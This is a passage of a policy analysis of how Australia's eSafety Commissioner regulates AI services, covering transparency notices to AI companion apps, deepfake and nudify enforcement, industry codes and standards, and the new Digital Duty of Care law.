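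The four companies are also a small and narrow sample. eSafety chose them because their companion services were among the most popular with Australian children, but most children use other chatbots. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion, and 79% had used either a companion or a general AI assistant. Character.AI had reached 5% of the children, and each of the other three services had reached about 1% or less. Just over half of the children who had used either kind of chatbot had used it for companion-like purposes, such as getting advice or talking about their feelings. Much of that use must have been on general assistants, whose makers did not receive these notices. Those makers are mostly far larger companies and may well have done more, but the March findings don't show whether they have.

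eSafety's published list of questions also did not include outside audits or researcher access, so the findings don't cover two of the measures that would have made the companies' own accounts easier to check.

### What the companies changed

By March 2026, all four companies had changed something or promised to:

- Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. It was also developing a way to detect distress in a user's messages.
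- Chai had stopped offering free access in Australia by 8 March 2026. It also improved its reporting tools and began redirecting some harmful messages. A subscription probably keeps many children out, but it isn't an age check.
- Nomi improved its detection of CSEA and self-harm material, added a hidden instruction telling its companions to reject both, and promised further age assurance.
- Chub AI blocked Australian users from the whole service.

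eSafety welcomed these changes and linked them to the notices. The dates make the link less certain. According to the findings, Chub AI blocked Australia on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before eSafety issued the notices, so the notice itself can't have been the cause, though earlier contact with eSafety might have been. Chai told eSafety that it offered no free access as of 8 March 2026, the day before most of the new codes on age-restricted material took effect. It didn't say when the change was made, but binding rules that were about to start may have been a stronger motive than questions about the previous winter. Either way, the pressure was legal. The statement had been available for more than two years by then, and these services had still not adopted some of its most basic measures.

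eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* classes these notices as non-periodic, so each company had to report only once, and it is unclear whether the improvements will last. eSafety can also require regular reports, which would have shown whether the new age checks worked and whether Nomi kept its promise. eSafety says it sent its next one-off notices, in April 2026, to the games services Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam.

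### The call for direct scrutiny

In November 2026 Inman Grant called for regulators to have the technical skill and legal power to examine platforms and AI systems themselves. She argued that company policies and assurances aren't enough to establish whether safeguards work, Telecompaper reported. That July she had complained that eSafety couldn't compel social media platforms to produce key documents. eSafety thought this made it unlikely to win penalties against them over the under-16 ban, according to Maguire (2026), *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*. She backed a bill that would let eSafety obtain documents from the outside firms that carry out age checks as well.

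The AI companion findings support her argument, up to a point. Anyone with an account can find some failures by claiming to be 18, mentioning self-harm and seeing what the chatbot replies. eSafety needed no new power for that, but it would need one to learn what share of dangerous conversations a filter misses, or whether a company acted on its own red-team results, because that information is inside the company. If a company has never measured its error rates, inspecting its records would reveal very little, so eSafety would need the power to run tests on the system or order the company to run them.

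## Which legal powers does it cite, and how have they been used?

eSafety cited three kinds of power in the statement. Under four complaint schemes it can order the removal of particular material. Under the Basic Online Safety Expectations it can make companies report on their safety work, and under industry codes and standards it can enforce safety rules across a section of the industry. In August 2023 only the complaint schemes were of much immediate use against AI-generated material. By December 2026 eSafety had used all three against AI services or the people who misuse them, and Parliament had passed a law to replace the codes and standards.

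| Power | August 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint schemes | Four schemes, which covered AI-made material that met their definitions | The same four, with a Federal Court penalty for deepfakes |
| Reporting notices | 13 issued; no mention of generative AI in the Expectations | Generative AI in the Expectations since 2024; notices to four AI companion companies |
| Codes and standards | Five codes registered, the search code sent back, two standards unwritten, class 2 codes not begun | The search code, both standards and nine codes on age-restricted material in force, with repeal due in about a year |

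### Complaint schemes

The four schemes cover class 1 and class 2 material, intimate images shared without consent, cyberbullying of children, and cyber abuse of adults. The definition of an intimate image includes images that only appear to show the person, so it covers fakes.

The thresholds differ by type of material. Abuse of an adult must be menacing, harassing or offensive, and probably intended to cause serious harm. The threshold for cyberbullying of a child is lower, but the material must still be likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child. The main issue for an intimate image is consent.

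Suppose a student makes two fakes of a classmate, one sexual and one that makes her look ridiculous. eSafety can order the removal of the sexual one without waiting for the platform to respond to a complaint. The classmate must first complain to the platform about the other one and wait 48 hours, and eSafety may then decide that it isn't serious enough. The Department of Infrastructure's September 2026 draft of the Digital Duty of Care law would cut the wait to 24 hours and let eSafety waive the complaint if the platform has no working way to make one. It would also let eSafety act without a new complaint when someone reposts material within six months of a removal notice, even if it has been cropped or edited. That would help with AI fakes, which are easy to alter and repost.

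The best-known deepfake case under the schemes is that of Anthony Rotondo, who posted pornographic deepfakes of prominent Australian women on a website devoted to such material. eSafety ordered him to remove them in 2023. He refused, saying the notice meant nothing to him because he wasn't an Australian resident. eSafety took him to the Federal Court, which ordered him not to share the images. He then emailed them to about 50 addresses, including eSafety's, and the court fined him A$25,000 for contempt. In September 2025 it ordered him to pay a further A$343,500 for breaching the Act.

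The case confirms that the existing law on intimate images covers deepfakes, and the penalty is large for an individual. But the court imposed the penalty almost two years after eSafety began proceedings, and eSafety knew who the man was. Many offenders are anonymous, and penalising an offender does not affect the software used to make the images.

### Reporting notices

eSafety had issued 13 reporting notices by August 2023: seven in August 2022, five the following February and one to Twitter in June 2023. The early notices were mainly about child abuse material on large platforms, and the last was about online hate. In 2024 the government added generative AI to the Expectations. Companies are now expected to consider users' safety when they design and operate it, according to eSafety's *Registration of the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024), a fact sheet.

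The notices have produced information that no outsider could have collected. In answer to one from March 2024, Google told eSafety that over about eleven months it had received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with its Gemini chatbot, and 86 of suspected AI-generated child exploitation material. The reports were unconfirmed and reveal little about how often Gemini's filters failed, but they were among the first figures of their kind from a large AI company. In its October 2025 notices to AI companion services, eSafety sought much more detail about how the products worked.

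eSafety fined X, formerly Twitter, A$610,500 in October 2023 for failing to answer its questions about child abuse material properly. X argued that it didn't have to reply because the notice had gone to Twitter, a company that no longer existed after a merger. The Federal Court rejected that argument a year later. Had X answered in full and admitted to doing nothing, it would have owed no penalty under the Expectations. The September draft would replace the Expectations too, as Mallesons noted.

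### Codes and standards

By August 2023, eSafety had registered five codes, covering social media, app stores, web hosting, internet providers and equipment makers. Industry associations had also drafted a search engine code, but Microsoft and Google then announced that they were adding generative AI to their search engines. eSafety sent the draft back because it no longer described the search engines accurately. That September, it registered a revised version that included measures against synthetic child abuse material.

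eSafety rejected two other drafts, one for designated internet services and one for messaging and similar services, and wrote standards in their place. The main dispute was over how far companies should have to look for illegal material. The associations' drafts would not have required file storage services to detect known child abuse images, which eSafety considered an unacceptable gap. When eSafety published its own drafts, Apple and others objected that mandatory detection could force companies to weaken encryption, which protects everyone's private files.

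eSafety kept the detection requirement but changed the wording. According to the eSafety fact sheet, providers of end-to-end encrypted storage don't have to do anything that would break or weaken encryption. Services can also take other appropriate action where detection isn't technically feasible or reasonably practicable, a test that weighs cost against the severity of the harm. This met much of the encryption objection, at the price of leaving some files that nobody checks.

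### The "high impact generative AI" category

The standard for designated internet services took effect on 22 December 2024. It covers class 1A and 1B material and puts AI services with weak safeguards in a separate category.

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) classes a service as "high impact generative AI" if people can use it to generate synthetic material that would be rated X18+ (explicit pornography) or refused classification. Almost any capable image generator would fit that description, but a service is excluded if its controls make the risk of such use "immaterial". An ordinary image generator could therefore move out of or into the category as its filters become stricter or looser.

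This wording is sensible because it rewards a company for reducing the risk without prescribing a method. Its weakness is that "immaterial" has no numerical threshold, and the company makes the first judgment about what qualifies.

Services in the category have to do the following, among other things:

- prevent people from using the AI features to produce CSEA and pro-terror material
- review and test their models regularly, and fix the faults they find
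- detect child sexual abuse material automatically in training data, prompts and outputs
- make the model's outputs distinguishable as AI-generated
- warn Australian users who look for child sexual abuse material that it is a crime

The duty to prevent harmful outputs probably matters more than the duty to detect "known" material. Known child abuse images are those that an expert organisation has verified and put in a database, such as the one run by the American clearing house for abuse reports. A newly generated image isn't in any database, but the legal definition of the material still covers it, because the definition includes depictions of someone who only "appears to be" a child.

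A company that leaves the category is still subject to the standard. Unless another exemption applies, it must assess the risk that people will use its service to generate, share or store class 1A or 1B material. Existing services had six months from the start date to complete the assessment, and new ones must do so before they open to Australians. A company must also repeat the assessment before making a material change, unless the change won't increase the risk.

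### Who is responsible?

eSafety had raised the problem of responsibility in the statement, since several companies may have a hand in one product. The standard puts the heaviest duties on whoever runs the service that Australians use, even if another company trained the model.

A model distribution platform, where people upload models for others to download, has different duties. It must require uploaders to take appropriate steps against the production of CSEA and pro-terror material. It must also respond to reports and act on breaches, including by closing accounts. But it generally isn't responsible for images that people make elsewhere with a model they downloaded. Hugging Face's changed terms put the first duty into practice, and the company could itself be in breach if it didn't enforce them.

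Businesses that supply ready-trained models to other businesses have the lightest duties. They need to answer eSafety's requests for risk assessments, tell it about changes that raise the risk, and keep records.

Under this scheme, responsibility falls mostly on whoever controls a running service. This leaves a gap for open models, because a developer who doesn't run a service and uploads a model to someone else's platform seems to be bound mainly by the platform's terms.

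### The action against nudify services

On 2 September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British-based company that it had breached the standard. The company ran some of the most popular nudify services, which together had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. eSafety found that the company had not done enough to stop people using the services to make CSEA material, and that its marketing had encouraged misuse.

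A formal warning is the mildest of eSafety's options, which also include infringement notices, enforceable undertakings and court action. The maximum penalty was much more severe, at $49.5 million, and Cyber Daily's *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe* (2026) gave the same figure for AI services generally. In November 2025 the company blocked Australian users. This ended its obligations because the standard applies only to services provided to people in Australia, although the services could continue elsewhere.

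The services later returned under new owners, with age checks. These checks may keep a 15-year-old from using a nudify service, but an adult who passes one can still upload a picture of a child, or of a colleague who never agreed. The standard requires services to have other controls to stop users from creating fake nudes of children. It usually doesn't cover fake nudes of adults, because they are not normally class 1 material.

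In 2026 eSafety also issued directions under the Age-Restricted Material Codes, the nine codes on pornography and other material unsuitable for children. The codes helped eSafety act against services that were open to children, but they don't ban nudify services for adults. An adult depicted in a fake nude still has to rely mainly on the image-based abuse scheme, usually after someone has shared the image or threatened to.

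Grok was harder to act against than a dedicated nudify service because most people use it for other things. When sexualised images made with Grok spread in January 2026, eSafety opened an inquiry and asked X about its safeguards. It assessed complaints about images of adults as image-based abuse and complaints about images of children under the class 1 scheme. Grok is also hard to classify under the codes and standards. Where more than one could apply, the service's main purpose determines which one does, but Grok is both a feature of a social network and a separate product.

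### The Digital Duty of Care

The law Parliament passed on 25 November 2026 shifts the emphasis from kinds of material to the design of services. According to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, online services will have to write a risk assessment every year. The law does not cover low-risk services, such as a café's website.

*Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI chatbots will also be barred from building emotional intimacy with children. This goes well beyond a ban on sexual conversation. It addresses a real concern about dependency, but companies will have to decide when a friendly chatbot that remembers a child's worries has become an intimate one. They will also need to know which users are children, and none of the four companion services that eSafety examined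 had a robust way to check.

The new power over nudify services is narrower and easier to apply. Under the Department of Infrastructure's draft, eSafety could act against an app or website designed or used mainly to generate fake nudes. It would send a notice to an app store or search engine, which would have 24 hours to remove the app, links or advertising. eSafety wouldn't need to find the operator or wait for someone to make an image of a particular victim. But people who already had the web address could still use the site, and a general tool like Grok probably wouldn't meet the "mainly" requirement.

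These notices may be available about a year before the duty takes effect, because the draft had them start the day after Royal Assent. The details may have changed, since the House of Representatives made 23 amendments, according to Stan, and the Greens negotiated more in the Senate.

Reports differ on the maximum penalty. The government first proposed A$109.2 million, according to MLex (2026). McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, reported that the Greens' amendments raised this to 5% of a company's global revenue, while Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) gave it as A$109 million or up to 5%. The difference matters for small AI companies but not for Google or Meta, because 5% is the larger sum for any company with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. If 5% were the only limit, a nudify company with revenue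 of A$10 million would risk at most A$500,000, about a hundredth of the present maximum. Keeping the fixed sum as an alternative would avoid this.

The Greens also obtained a right for individuals to sue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original plan had no dedicated way for people to seek compensation for harm. Someone depicted in a deepfake that spread because of a platform's poor design might now have a claim against the platform, though suing an anonymous nudify operator overseas would be much less promising.

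Most of the criticism of the law was about free speech. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called it "authoritarian", and Senator Sarah Henderson objected to its "undefined concepts of harm". The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vague harms and very large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition had also complained, in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, that the draft gave the communications minister too much power.

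The minister, Anika Wells, replied that the provisions on hatred of women were about protecting children from material that promotes violence and harassment, and "not about disagreeing with feminism or about expressing an opinion". She said that a 5% penalty fell between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%, and that European courts tended to impose only part of the maximum. Her first answer explains the law's purpose but doesn't address Brat's point about incentives. A platform that risks a huge fine for leaving harmful posts up, and little for taking lawful ones down, has a reason to remove too much. This objection applies most strongly to political argument on social media, and much less to removing a nudify app from an app store, which affects hardly any lawful speech.

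McGuirk reports that Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. By then the duty may have been in force for only a few months, and the codes and standards will no longer apply if Parliament kept the draft's timetable. Unless the repeal also restored the codes and standards, eSafety would have fewer powers over AI services than it has now.
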